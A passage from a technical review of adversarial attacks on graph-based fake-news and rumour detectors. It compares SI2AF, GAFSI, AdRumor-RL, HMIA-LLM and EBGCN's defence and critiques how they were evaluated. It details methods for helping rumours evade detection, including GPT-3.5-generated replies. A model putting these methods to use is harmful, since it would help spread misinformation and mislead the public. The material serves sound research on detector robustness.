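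Zeng and colleagues later reran the attack on five detectors with the same numbers of accounts. On false PolitiFact items, bots alone did slightly better than the three account types together against three detectors, and much better against the other two. If this holds more widely, an attacker may not need to buy or build up accounts with long, clean histories, which would make the attack much cheaper.

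### The effect of popularity

The dilution formula predicts that popular posts are harder to flip. Wang and colleagues tested this on false PolitiFact posts with a fixed group of 10 crowd workers. Against GCN, the attack succeeded on 30% of posts with fewer than 10 sharers, 15% of posts with 10 to 99, and 6% of posts with 100 or more. Against GraphSAGE, the rates were 21%, 11% and 3%.

Part of this drop may have existed before the attack, because a detector has less information about posts with few sharers and may misclassify them more often. Wang and colleagues do not give each group's error rate before the attack. GAT's figures were 16%, 14% and 3%. The first two are about the same as its normal error rate on all posts, so the attack may have had no effect on those two groups.

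Zhu and colleagues increase the attack budget with the number of original sharers, so popularity should make little difference according to the dilution formula. They still found lower success rates for more popular posts, at least among posts with fewer than 100 sharers. One likely reason is that their attack picks the most useful accounts first, so each additional account tends to contribute less.

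### The same attack in three papers

Zhu and colleagues also reran the multi-agent attack on the user–post graph, so there are three sets of results. The table compares success rates on false items.

| Detector | PolitiFact: Wang and colleagues | PolitiFact: Zhu and colleagues | PolitiFact: Zeng and colleagues | GossipCop: Wang and colleagues | GossipCop: Zhu and colleagues | GossipCop: Zeng and colleagues |
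|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92% | 97% | 21% | 64% | 63% | 78% |
| GAT | 33% | 43% | 30% | 21% | 21% | 80% |
| GraphSAGE | 28% | 56% | 35% | 36% | 31% | 13% |

On PolitiFact, GCN is by far the easiest detector to fool in two of the papers and the hardest in the third. Zeng and colleagues' GCN already misclassified 18% of all PolitiFact posts before the attack, so the 21% may reflect almost no effect. Different budgets could explain some of the gap between Zhu and colleagues' results and the others, but Zeng and colleagues used the same numbers of accounts as Wang and colleagues. The remaining differences probably come from how each group trained its detectors, chose its accounts or ran the attack.

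These results do not support a ranking of the three designs. They also give little reason to expect that learning a weight for each edge is enough to protect a detector. GAT learns such weights, and attacks on it still have success rates from 21% to 80% on GossipCop. But its training did not specifically encourage low weights for fake shares.

### SI2AF: attacking a whole community

Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier attacks treat each target in isolation, although the surrounding posts and accounts also affect its classification. Their attack, SI2AF, first divides the user–post graph into communities of closely connected accounts and posts.

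It finds these communities with *structural entropy*, the average number of bits needed to describe each step of a random walk through the graph. Suppose a graph has two groups, each with two users who have both shared the same two posts, and one extra share connects the groups. Without communities, each step takes about 2.97 bits on average. Identifying each node by its position within its group, and identifying the group only when the walk crosses into it, lowers the average to 2.09 bits because crossings are rare.

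SI2AF builds a tree of communities within communities and adjusts it to make the total entropy as small as it can. Each community α in the tree contributes

−(g / V) log₂(Vα / Vparent),

where g is the total weight of the links leaving the community and V is the sum of all nodes' link weights in the graph. Vα and Vparent are the same sum for the community and for the larger one that contains it. Links count for more when a user's past posts resemble the post they shared.

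The attack then estimates each account's influence by adding up similar terms along the path from the top of the tree to the account. It ranks the accounts by influence and divides them into bots, cyborgs and crowd workers in proportion to the budget. On PolitiFact, it classes about the top 12% as crowd workers, whether or not they have a clean record. Zeng and colleagues argue that this method separates accounts better than counting shares does, and they prove a theorem about the simple case with one level and equal link weights. But in that case influence depends only on the number of shares, so accounts with the same number still tie. Any finer distinction has to come from the communities and the link weights.

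For each target, SI2AF can use its accounts in three ways:

- A direct attack shares the target.
- An indirect attack shares true posts from the target's community.
- A feedback attack shares other false posts from the same community.

Under the reward scheme of Wang and colleagues, lowering a false post's score from 0.9 to 0.51 earns the same −1 as doing nothing, so the agents can't tell that they are making progress. SI2AF addresses this by adding partial rewards. The agents receive 1 if the target's label flips. Otherwise, they receive the fraction of other false posts in the community that the detector gets wrong. If half of those posts have flipped, the agents receive 0.5 and can learn from it even though the target has not flipped.

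Zeng and colleagues tested SI2AF on GAT, GCN, GraphSAGE, BiGCN and GCAN, a detector that uses attention to combine a post's text with information about the users who spread it. The success rates were:

| Detector | PolitiFact, false | PolitiFact, true | GossipCop, false | GossipCop, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 41% | 69% | 90% | 32% |
| GCN | 31% | 56% | 87% | 52% |
| GraphSAGE | 41% | 49% | 21% | 42% |
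| BiGCN | 28% | 45% | 60% | 47% |
| GCAN | 34% | 19% | 88% | 46% |

SI2AF had the highest success rate of any attack in all 20 cases, beating the next best by 1 to 22 percentage points. Some of these leads are tiny, since three points on the 62 PolitiFact targets is about two posts. When Zeng and colleagues restricted both attacks to a single type of account, SI2AF beat the multi-agent attack in only 39 of 60 comparisons.

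The benefit of the extra strategies varied by detector. On false GossipCop posts, direct attacks alone fooled GAT 85% of the time, and the full method raised this to 90%. Direct attacks alone fooled BiGCN 28% of the time. Adding either indirect or feedback attacks made little difference, but using all three raised the rate to 60%.

SI2AF also lost less of its effect on popular posts. Against GraphSAGE on false PolitiFact posts, its success rate was 44% for posts with fewer than 10 sharers and 35% for those with at least 100, while the multi-agent attack dropped from 38% to 24%. This could be because SI2AF can also change the posts and accounts around the target. It may also add more shares, since its objective limits the number of accounts but not shares, and it can use all of its accounts on each target, starting from the clean graph each time. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many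 shares it added.

### Retraining on the attacked graph

Zeng and colleagues then used the attack to improve the detectors. They ran the trained agents on every target, added the resulting shares to the graph, and retrained each detector on the altered graph with the correct labels. They report that retraining reduced the attack's damage on false GossipCop posts by an average of 41.54%, where damage is the drop in the predicted probability that a post is false.

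SI2AF still badly affected the retrained detectors. Before an attack, they gave false posts an average probability of 84% to 93% of being false, depending on the detector. Under SI2AF, this average fell to between 54% and 62%. That is above the usual 50% threshold, but many individual posts could still fall below it. Zeng and colleagues do not report the attack's success rate after retraining, which would show how many did.

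The choice of test data matters even more, because the retraining procedure adds fake shares around the target posts themselves and the training loss, as written, includes every post's correct label. Zeng and colleagues do not mention keeping some targets aside for the test. If they tested on the same targets, the detector had already seen the correct labels and may also have learned to distrust the particular accounts involved. A stronger test would use new posts and new accounts. It would also train the agents again, this time against the retrained detector, since Zeng and colleagues describe training them only before the retraining.

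The tests with three other attacks are better evidence, because the detectors had not been trained on the shares those attacks add. Average probabilities were between 58% and 76%, and Zeng and colleagues write that retraining reduced the damage from each attack. However, their table has no matching figures for detectors without retraining, so it is unclear how much retraining helped against each one.

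The retraining results also cover only false posts. A detector that had become more likely to label any post false would do well on this test while mislabelling more true posts, so the 41.54% is hard to interpret without the error rate on true posts.

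## Attacks that add posts to the propagation tree

Two attacks on propagation trees, GAFSI and HMIA-LLM, appeared in 2024, and both often succeeded. Wang and colleagues had expected such attacks to need too many accounts and to be caught by simple outlier checks.

Whether an attacker needs many accounts depends on how the detector represents each reply. BiGCN uses only the reply's text, so twenty replies from one account have the same effect as one reply each from twenty accounts. The UPFD detectors represent each reply by its author's past posts, so the attacker needs accounts with suitable past posts. The prediction about outlier checks remains untested for GAFSI because Zhu and colleagues did not run the attack against one.

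### Who posts, where and what

An attacker who adds a reply can choose the account, the post to answer and the text. The small tree from the first section shows why these choices matter. In that tree, replies A and B doubt the claim and C endorses it, and the pooled score was 0.338, where a higher score means more doubt. Adding a single reply changes the score as follows:

| New reply | Attached to | Score |
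|---|---|---|
| endorses the claim | the source | 0.200 |
| endorses the claim | A, a doubting reply | 0.158 |
| endorses the claim | C, an endorsing reply | 0.284 |
| empty | the source | 0.263 |
| expresses doubt | the source | 0.426 |

The new reply adds its own value to the average and changes the values of its neighbours. An endorsement under A cancels A's doubt, so it lowers the score more than a reply to the source does. C expresses no doubt, so an endorsement under C lowers the score only by adding one more post to the average.

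An empty reply lowers the score for much the same reason. Empty replies can reduce the doubt towards zero but cannot turn it into endorsement, so if the detector's threshold were zero, no number of them would change the label.

In this example, the choice of account makes no difference because each post's value comes from its text. In a UPFD detector, the value comes from the author's past posts, so an attacker would control it by choosing the account instead of the text.

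### AdRumor-RL: pushing rumours down a ranking

*Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection*, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues, predates both GAFSI and HMIA-LLM. It uses a graph between a user–post graph and a set of trees, with users, posts and comments as nodes. Its attack, AdRumor-RL, controls a random 20% of the authors and adds edges only between these users and the posts they wrote, which corresponds to the accounts reposting each other.

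Lyu and colleagues assume that a platform ranks posts by suspicion and removes those at the top. The attacker therefore tries to lower

J = (1/Z) Σ wᵢ / log(rᵢ + 1),

where rᵢ is the rank of rumour i (1 is the most suspicious), wᵢ is its influence and Z scales the total to between 0 and 1. Influence depends on how well connected the post's sharers are and how many reposts and comments it has. Moving a rumour from first place to third halves its contribution, because log 4 is twice log 2. Moving it from 100th to 102nd changes almost nothing, so the attack concentrates on influential rumours near the top.

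The targets also affect one another. If one rumour drops in the ranking, another of the attacker's rumours may take its place, when the attacker would prefer an unrelated post to do so. A new edge can also shift suspicion from one rumour to another, which helps hide the first but makes the second easier to detect.

AdRumor-RL handles this with reinforcement learning. It first chooses two connected parts of the graph, then a user and a post to link. It estimates the value of each option with a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as how suspicious the target already is, how many edges the attack has added nearby, and whether harmless posts with similar scores could take the target's place. A weighted sum is easy to inspect, so detector designers can see which weaknesses the attack exploits. Replacing these features with features learned by a neural network made the attack far less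 effective.

Lyu and colleagues tested AdRumor-RL against six detectors. Depending on the detector, it lowered J by 9% to 18% on Weibo with 80 added edges, and by 2% to 24% on PHEME with 60. It did better than every other attack on all six detectors, though sometimes only slightly. Against GraphSAGE on PHEME, it lowered J by 0.034, while a simple rule that picked the rumour contributing most to J and then chose its new links at random lowered it by 0.031.

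We cannot tell from these reductions how many rumours would escape removal, because that depends on how far down the list the platform goes. Lyu and colleagues attacked posts from the detectors' training set. Five of the six detectors classified at least 97% of the Weibo training posts correctly, but none got above about 72% on new posts. The attack might work better or worse on rumours whose labels were not used in training.

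AdRumor-RL also needs a lot of feedback. It trains for 1,000 runs and measures how the ranking changes after each added edge, which takes about 80,000 checks on Weibo. An outsider could not test that many reposts on a live platform without drawing attention.

### GAFSI: existing accounts and copied text

GAFSI avoids these trials by using gradients from surrogate models. A gradient measures how much the surrogate's output would change if one input increased slightly. The attack makes its three choices in order.

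GAFSI first chooses which accounts to use. It averages the gradients of the wrong label's score over all the replies in the target's tree. This gives a vector w with one number for each feature that describes an account. An account with features x scores x · w. If w is (0.6, −0.2), for example, an account with features (1, 0) scores 0.6 and one with features (1, 1) scores 0.4, so the first is more useful. GAFSI shortlists the accounts with the highest scores. From this shortlist, it repeatedly picks the account whose link to the target would most increase the loss of a second surrogate, trained on the user–post graph.

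A longer shortlist makes the attack more effective against detectors that use the user–post graph but less effective against those that use the propagation tree. If the shortlist has only as many accounts as the attack needs, the second surrogate has no effect on which accounts are used, and the attack does poorly against user–post graph detectors.

Each chosen account then sends one post. GAFSI calculates the gradient for every possible edge between a new post and an existing one, adds the edge with the largest gradient, and continues until every new post has exactly one parent. The new posts start out empty. To fill them, GAFSI calculates which text features would raise the score for the wrong label, compares a random sample of existing posts with those features, and copies the best match.

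The table gives the share of items that each tree-based detector misclassified before and after the attack. The attack added as many fake posts to each item's propagation tree as the item had original sharers.

| Detector | PolitiFact, false | PolitiFact, true | GossipCop, false | GossipCop, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | 21% → 91% | 10% → 92% | 4% → 63% | 5% → 78% |
| UPFD-GCN | 26% → 98% | 10% → 72% | 2% → 85% | 5% → 84% |
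| UPFD-GraphSAGE | 26% → 96% | 13% → 86% | 2% → 68% | 5% → 68% |
| UPFD-GAT | 27% → 48% | 14% → 52% | 2% → 75% | 6% → 64% |

The attack flipped at least 89% of the false PolitiFact items that BiGCN had classified correctly. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison, a gradient method called SGA, left BiGCN with an error rate of only 31%. But the comparison is unfair to the earlier attacks, because Zhu and colleagues had to adapt them to trees and did so by giving the fake posts random parents and no text, which is the only thing BiGCN uses.

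The UPFD results are a better comparison because these detectors ignore the text of the replies. SGA made them misclassify 55%, 89% and 45% of false PolitiFact items, in table order, so GAFSI was far ahead on only one of the three. GAFSI's lead was much larger on false GossipCop items, where SGA never got above 21%. Some of the lead could still come from GAFSI's choice of parents rather than its choice of accounts.

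Zhu and colleagues tested the choice of parents separately on the UPFD detectors. Having every fake post reply directly to the source worked nearly as well as choosing parents by gradient, so an attacker could skip that step and lose little. The gap was 2 to 9 percentage points on PolitiFact and 2 to 14 on GossipCop.

Random parents also worked about as well against UPFD-GraphSAGE and UPFD-GAT, but much less well against UPFD-GCN. On PolitiFact, UPFD-GCN misclassified 79% of items when the fake posts replied to the source, 84% when GAFSI chose the parents, and only 37% when the parents were random. The GossipCop figures were almost the same (82%, 84% and 39%).

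### HMIA-LLM: generated replies

GAFSI can only copy text that someone has already posted. HMIA-LLM, the attack by Luo and colleagues, uses a language model to write new replies. They tested it against four detectors on three datasets, compared it with three other attacks, and concluded that it seriously weakens current rumour detectors.

HMIA-LLM chooses which post to attach a reply to, but it doesn't choose accounts. It gives each existing post an influence score based on √(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ is the number of links the post has and dᵥ is the number a neighbour has, and places the new reply under the post with the highest score. In a tree that is close to a star, this will usually be the source, and each fake reply gives the source another link, which keeps its score the highest. HMIA-LLM therefore probably places most of its replies where GAFSI's simplest variant does.

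The added posts have to stay on topic but differ in meaning from the source post. When a GNN mixes the source post's features with those of dissimilar replies, the combined features are less typical of a rumour.

Zhang and colleagues ran HMIA-LLM with GPT-3.5 and up to 50 replies per tree. They attacked the detectors BiGCN, GACL and GARD; GARD learns how the meaning of posts changes as a conversation develops. The attack changes only rumours, which are about half of each dataset, so the last two columns show double the overall drop as an estimate of the drop on rumours.

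| Detector | Accuracy, Twitter | Accuracy, Weibo | Estimated drop on rumours, Twitter | Estimated drop on rumours, Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | 89.8% → 76.0% | 91.4% → 64.6% | 27 points | 54 points |
| GACL | 87.5% → 53.5% | 92.0% → 49.3% | 68 points | 85 points |
| GARD | 89.2% → 68.5% | 93.1% → 71.9% | 41 points | 42 points |

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks prepared on the target detector itself and attacks prepared on a different detector. Attacks prepared on BiGCN or GACL hardly affected GARD on Weibo, where its accuracy stayed above 90%. An attack prepared on GARD lowered BiGCN's accuracy on Weibo to 56.5%, while one prepared on BiGCN itself lowered it only to 64.6%.

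A likely reason that practising on a surrogate detector helps is that the attack stops adding replies once the label flips. If the attacker watches the surrogate's label and the surrogate is harder to fool than the target, the attack adds more replies before it stops, and the target then has to classify a tree that contains all of them.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the generated replies with empty replies or with 50 ordinary ones, so their results cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the larger tree.

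### EAT-GNN: generated features

Fan and colleagues sped up the attack by training two small neural networks in advance. One generates the fake post's features from the target's features, the average features of its neighbours and the target's label. The other scores the possible edges between the fake post and the existing nodes, and the attack uses the highest-scoring edge. Once the networks are trained, attacking a new item takes only a few milliseconds because it requires no search.

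Against UPFD-GAT, EAT-GNN succeeded on 95% of false PolitiFact items, compared with 48% for GAFSI, the largest difference between the two attacks on any UPFD detector. EAT-GNN did slightly worse than GAFSI on the other two UPFD detectors, with 90% against UPFD-GCN and 91% against UPFD-GraphSAGE. It may do better against UPFD-GAT because that detector can learn to give most existing accounts little weight, while EAT-GNN can invent features that get around this. A real attacker would have to build an account whose past posts produced those features, which could take far longer than a few milliseconds.

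Fan and colleagues also ran several attacks on Weibo. Against the three UPFD detectors, EAT-GNN succeeded on 89% to 95% of false items, HMIA-LLM on 64% to 79% and GAFSI on 55% to 87%. They do not give the detectors' error rates on Weibo before the attacks, so some of these successes may be items the detectors already got wrong.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, HMIA-LLM also worked on true items, with success rates between 56% and 93% across the three datasets. The method may therefore be as useful for discrediting true posts as for hiding rumours, although Zhang and colleagues used it only to hide rumours.

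### Which shapes look true

All of these attacks change both the tree's shape and its content. In *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) studied shape alone, using classifiers with no information about the text or the accounts.

They describe a tree by the eigenvalues of matrices that represent it. One of these matrices is the Laplacian, L = D − A, where A has a 1 for every pair of linked posts and D has each post's number of links on its diagonal. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L is called the algebraic connectivity. It is low when a tree has large parts joined by a single link, and higher when the tree is compact. Eigenvalues can distinguish trees that have the same values on the usual measures. Cai and Zafarani give an example of two nine-post trees with the same depth, maximum breadth and structural virality, but with algebraic connectivities of 0.166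 and 0.198.

They derived 35 measures from the eigenvalues and used them in a simple classifier, which was not very accurate. It reached 59.4% on Weibo22, a newer collection of 2,761 Weibo trees, but 55% of these trees belong to false rumours, so always answering "false" would do almost as well. On Twitter16, which has four classes, it reached 33.6%, compared with 27% for always choosing the largest class. Ordinary measures such as depth and breadth did about as well as the eigenvalue measures.

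Cai and Zafarani then used the classifier to find out which tree shapes lead it to predict false or true news. They took a tree, tried moving each reply that had no replies of its own to every other possible parent, and made the move that most increased the predicted probability of "fake". They repeated this step, which changed the tree's shape but not its number of posts. In their example, the tree's depth grew from 2 to 5, and it developed one long, heavy branch. When they started from the same tree and chose moves that lowered the probability instead, the tree became more balanced and its widest level narrower.

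The pattern was too inconsistent for a manipulator to use as a simple rule. In another example, Cai and Zafarani kept making the tree broader, and the probability of "fake" rose and fell before dropping sharply at the last step. Adding fake replies directly to the source post makes a tree broader, but could move a shape-based score in either direction.

This procedure is also more powerful than a real attack, because it moves other people's replies. A manipulator can only add new replies and choose where they go, and each one makes the tree larger. A detector that used only the tree's shape would be so inaccurate even before an attack that there would be little reason to attack it.

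### Structure or content?

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues separates the two more directly. They trained four tree-based detectors on the text of the replies, then varied only what the fake posts contained: nothing, text from random existing posts, or text that GAFSI chose. The table gives the error rates.

| Detector | Dataset | No attack | Empty posts | Random text | Chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
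| BiGCN | PolitiFact | 12% | 14% | 20% | 91% |
| UPFD-GCN | PolitiFact | 10% | 13% | 19% | 95% |
| UPFD-GraphSAGE | PolitiFact | 11% | 13% | 14% | 68% |
| UPFD-GAT | PolitiFact | 11% | 12% | 12% | 48% |
| BiGCN | GossipCop | 4% | 12% | 12% | 71% |
| UPFD-GCN | GossipCop | 3% | 4% | 17% | 70% |
| UPFD-GraphSAGE | GossipCop | 2% | 2% | 20% | 27% |
| UPFD-GAT | GossipCop | 2% | 2% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the full attack raised the error rate by nearly 57 percentage points. Adding empty posts accounted for about 2 of those points, filling the posts with random text added about 8, and choosing the text added the remaining 46. Doubling the number of posts in the tree had very little effect when the new posts were empty.

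The datasets differed in how much choosing the text mattered, which the averages don't show. On GossipCop, random text raised the error rates of UPFD-GraphSAGE and UPFD-GAT by 18 and 23 percentage points over empty posts, and choosing the text added only another 7 and 14. An attacker could therefore copy posts at random and still get more than half of the increase against these two detectors.

The 2 points may understate the effect of structure. GAFSI chose the fake posts' parents using a surrogate trained on account features, so these may not have been the best positions for fooling detectors trained on text. Position can also matter more once the posts have effective features. In the earlier test on UPFD-GCN, attaching the same accounts' fake posts to the source instead of to random parents more than doubled the error rate on both datasets, because structure determined how far the harmful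 features spread.

AdRumor-RL provides the best evidence that changing edges alone can be enough to fool a detector. One of its targets, RGCN-G, is a GNN with the text removed. On PHEME, the attack reduced J by 24% for RGCN-G and by 11% for the same network with text. On Weibo, it reduced J by about 9% for both. The text may therefore offer some protection when an attacker changes only the edges, but not reliably.

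Most proposed detectors use text or account histories, and added posts mislead these detectors mainly through their content. A fake reply to the source is still a reply to the source, so a defence that judges edges has no incorrect link to find. It has to use the features of the two posts to give the link little weight.

Even a defence that correctly identifies a fake edge may not undo the attack. In the small tree, one fake endorsement under the source lowered the score from 0.338 to 0.200. If the defence cut that edge completely but left the fake reply in the readout, the score would recover only about halfway, to 0.271, because the detector would still average over five posts instead of four.

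## How edge-wise consistency training works

Wei and colleagues designed EBGCN (edge-enhanced Bayesian graph convolutional network) to identify unreliable replies and give their edges little weight, so as to limit how far their content spreads through the graph. EBGCN keeps BiGCN's top-down and bottom-up networks but recalculates each edge's weight from the features of the two posts it joins, a step called edge inference. It trains this step with an extra loss that needs no edge labels.

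Wei and colleagues were motivated partly by manipulation. They write that rumour producers create fake supporting tweets and remove opposing ones to evade detection. They also wanted to deal with incomplete and mistaken records. They ran all their experiments on the datasets as collected, without adding any manipulation.

### From two posts to an edge weight

In BiGCN, every recorded edge starts with a weight of 1. EBGCN starts with the same weights and then adjusts them. For two linked posts i and j, it calculates

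gₜ = fₑ(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖; θₜ),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the posts' current representations and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them. The function fₑ is a small network with learned parameters θₜ. The new weight is

a′ᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × Σₜ σ(Wₜgₜ + bₜ),

where aᵢⱼ is the old weight, Wₜ and bₜ are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The sum runs over T latent relation types, meaning types that nobody defines. One type might come to represent agreement and another dispute, but the method does not require this, and Wei and colleagues do not report what the types represent. Each type contributes between 0 and 1, so the new weight can be from 0 to T times the old one. Edge inference can therefore strengthen edges as well as weaken them, and the new weight is not a probability that the edge is genuine.

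The formula also doesn't require similar posts to have a heavier edge between them, so training could in principle make that edge lighter. In the one example Wei and colleagues show, though, the edge to an irrelevant reply became lighter, as they intend.

### The consistency loss

The datasets do not label edges as reliable or unreliable, so EBGCN produces two descriptions of each edge and adds a loss that penalises disagreement between them.

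One description uses the scores from the weight formula, sₜ = Wₜgₜ + bₜ, and converts them into probabilities for the T types:

pₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

This conversion is called a softmax. The other description, which is the Bayesian part of the method, treats the weight of each type as uncertain. It gives type t a Gaussian distribution N(μₜ, δₜ²), and two further networks calculate the mean μₜ and the variance δₜ² from the values g₁ to g_T. A large variance means a very uncertain weight. The Gaussians give a second set of probabilities for the types, qₜ.

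The edge loss is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

L_e = E[Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / qₜ)].

It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. EBGCN adds it to the ordinary classification loss L_c, which compares the predicted label of each tree with the correct one. The total is

γL_c + (1 − γ)L_e,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets the balance between the two losses.

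In their derivation, Wei and colleagues call the Gaussian a prior in one place and an approximate posterior in another, and their formula for p does not show where a weight drawn from the Gaussian would enter. There may therefore be more than one way to implement q.

A more important problem is that p and q both come from the same distances between posts, so their agreement shows only that two parts of the model have learned to describe the distance in the same way. It is not independent evidence about the edge. Elsewhere in machine learning, "consistency training" usually means training a model to give the same answer for an item and an altered copy of it, but EBGCN does not make altered copies.

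### One update by hand

Suppose each post has three features: how much it discusses the claim, how much it discusses something else, and whether it doubts (+1) or endorses (−1). The source post is (2, 0, 0) and has three replies:

- A is a genuine reply that doubts the claim: (2, 0, 1).
- B is off-topic and praises something unrelated: (0, 2, −1).
- P is a planted reply. The manipulator copied its text from someone else's endorsement of the claim: (2, 0, −1).

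The distances from the source are 1 for A, √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 for B, and 1 for P. Suppose there are two relation types, gₜ equals the distance d, and training has produced the scores s₁ = 3 − 2d and s₂ = 1 − d.

| Reply | Distance | Scores | New edge weight | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, genuine doubt | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.73 + 0.50 = 1.23 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| B, off-topic | 3 | −3, −2 | 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 | 0.27, 0.73 |
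| P, planted | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.73 + 0.50 = 1.23 | 0.73, 0.27 |

Edge inference nearly removes the off-topic reply, but it gives the planted reply the same weight as the genuine one. If the manipulator had copied the source post, the distance would be 0 and the weight 1.68, higher than that of any reply that added something new.

The bottom-up network then combines the replies at the source. To keep the arithmetic short, take a weighted average in which the source's link to itself has a weight of 1, and follow only the doubt feature. With inferred weights and no planted reply, the source's value is (1.23 − 0.17) / (1 + 1.23 + 0.17) = 0.44. The other values follow in the same way:

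| Edge weights | Without P | With P |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Inferred | 0.44 | −0.05 |

The inferred weights do better in both columns because B's irrelevant praise no longer cancels A's doubt. But adding P lowers the value by 0.49 with inferred weights and by 0.25 with fixed ones. The drop is larger with inferred weights because the off-topic reply has little weight, so each on-topic reply, including the planted one, matters more.

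The consistency loss does not help separate A from P. If the Gaussian means lead to q = (0.6, 0.4) at a distance of 1 and (0.5, 0.5) at a distance of 3, and we ignore the variances, the KL divergence is about 0.04 for both A and P and 0.11 for B. B's larger loss means that the two descriptions of its edge disagree, not that the edge is unreliable. Training could remove the disagreement by changing either description.

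The loss also barely constrains how strong an edge is. If both of B's scores rose by 4, from (−3, −2) to (1, 2), its edge weight would rise from 0.17 to 1.61. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so p would stay the same and, with q unchanged, so would the consistency loss. The loss affects how an edge is divided among the relation types, while the overall weight depends mostly on what helps to classify the training trees. With only one type, p would always be 1 and there would be nothing to compare.

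### What new edge weights cannot fix

The example gave A and P the same weight because the formula doesn't use any information about who posted them. The version of EBGCN in faknow, a public software library, works the same way. Its documentation lists the model's inputs as the posts' features, the edges in both directions, the position of each source post and the tree each post belongs to. If the features describe only the text, a reply from a long-established account gets the same weight as identical text from an account created that morning. A developer could add account details to the features, but the formula would then measure how similar two authors are, not whether either can be trusted.

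Text similarity is also a rough guide to relevance. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, Wei and colleagues describe each post by scores for 5,000 words, as Bian and colleagues did for BiGCN. Suppose that every word counts as 1 and the source post has nine different words. A three-word reply that shares none of them is at a distance of √12, or about 3.46, whether it is a relevant question such as "is this true" or an advert for sunglasses. An empty reply is closer, at 3, and a copy of the source is at 0. If weight falls with distance, a sceptical reader's short question gets less weight than an empty reply and far less than a copy. Word embeddings, which Wei and colleagues tried on PHEME, should reduce this problem because they give related words similar features.

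Retweets may be even easier to fake. A plain retweet repeats the source post's text, so in a dataset that stores this text, its distance from the source is zero. Bought retweets would then look as reliable as any edge can. If fₑ compared each feature separately instead of using a single distance, it could give some words more weight than others, but an exact copy would still show no difference.

Edge inference multiplies existing weights, so it cannot restore a missing edge, whose weight is zero. If a manipulator removes an opposing reply, one of the two tactics that Wei and colleagues describe, EBGCN has no edge to reweight. If Twitter's data attribute a retweet to the source instead of to the retweet that the user saw, EBGCN can weaken the wrong edge but cannot add the right one.

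According to the equations, EBGCN infers new edge weights from the posts' initial features but applies them only in the second of its two layers. The first layer uses the original edges, so a planted reply's features reach its parent once at full strength, even if edge inference then cuts the edge completely.

Mean pooling limits the benefit further, as in the small tree in the previous section. Suppose a manipulator adds 10 replies to a tree with 20 genuine posts. The planted replies make up a third of the pooled average, even if every planted edge has a weight of zero. If the genuine posts average 0.3 on the doubt feature and the planted ones average −0.6, the pooled value is (20 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.6) / 30 = 0.

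Weakening the edge can make things worse in the top-down network, where a reply mixes its own features with those of the post it answers. In the worked example, P has a doubt value of −1 and the source has 0, so P's value after one update is −1 / (1 + w), where w is the edge weight. This is −0.45 when w = 1.23 and −0.86 when w = 0.17. A weaker edge keeps P's content out of the source in the bottom-up network, but in the top-down network it leaves P's content less diluted when it enters the average.

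The version of EBGCN in faknow probably appends the source post's features to every node, as BiGCN does, since it needs the position of the source, but this does not remove the planted text from the average. A readout that gave each post its own weight would address the problem more directly. *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) learns an importance score for each post and multiplies the post's features by it before pooling. A planted post with a score near zero would contribute almost nothing to the pooled total, although an attacker could try to write posts that score highly.

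Both terms of the loss are computed only on the trees as collected. L_c compares predictions with the correct labels, and L_e compares two descriptions of the edges. EBGCN never trains on a tree together with a copy that contains planted replies, so neither term trains it to give both the same label. Wei and colleagues do not mention the random edge deletion that BiGCN uses in training, and the training settings in faknow include a deletion rate for BiGCN but none for EBGCN.

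### Results on ordinary data

Wei and colleagues ran BiGCN's public code alongside EBGCN and obtained the following accuracies:

| Dataset | How they split the data | BiGCN | EBGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | five random parts | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| Twitter16 | five random parts | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| PHEME | one event held out at a time | 49.2% | 69.0% |
| PHEME, with word embeddings | one event held out at a time | 56.9% | 71.5% |

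The gains on the Twitter datasets amount to about 31 of 1,490 items and 25 of 818. Wei and colleagues give no margins of error. They also chose EBGCN's settings on one of the five parts of the data that they used for testing, which could have favoured EBGCN slightly. Four of the seven baselines in their table have the same scores on Twitter16 as on Twitter15, probably because of a copying error. The BiGCN scores differ, so the error does not affect the main comparison.

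A more serious problem is that random splits put posts about the same event in both the training and test data. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found that Twitter15 has 80 source posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. A detector that learns to associate his name with this label from the posts in the training data will do well on those in the test data. When Wu and Hooi kept each event entirely in either the training or the test data, the accuracy of eight detectors fell from 74–89% to 31–43% on Twitter15, and by a similar amount on Twitter16. The eight included BiGCN but not EBGCN, whose scores on these two datasets also come from random splits.

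PHEME is different because Wei and colleagues tested on events that were not in the training data. This makes EBGCN's lead of nearly 20 points the most interesting result in the paper. They describe it as a 40.2% improvement, measured relative to BiGCN's score (69.0 / 49.2 = 1.402). A plausible reason for the lead is that EBGCN's edge weights depend on how far apart two posts are and not on particular names or places, so what it learns about edges might carry over to a new event.

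But EBGCN was compared with a low BiGCN score. Always choosing "true", the largest class in PHEME, would be right for 44% of all the rumours. The four older methods, whose scores come from earlier papers, reached only 31% to 36%. *All-in-one* (2018), which used the same kind of test, also notes that always choosing the largest class gives fairly high accuracy. Changing BiGCN's text features to word embeddings, with no change to the edges, raised its accuracy by 7.7 points and reduced EBGCN's lead to 14.6 points.

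EBGCN's lead in macro F1, which weights all classes equally, was 16.2 points with the original features and 9.2 with word embeddings. Its macro F1 fell from 62.9 to 57.5 with embeddings, even though its accuracy rose.

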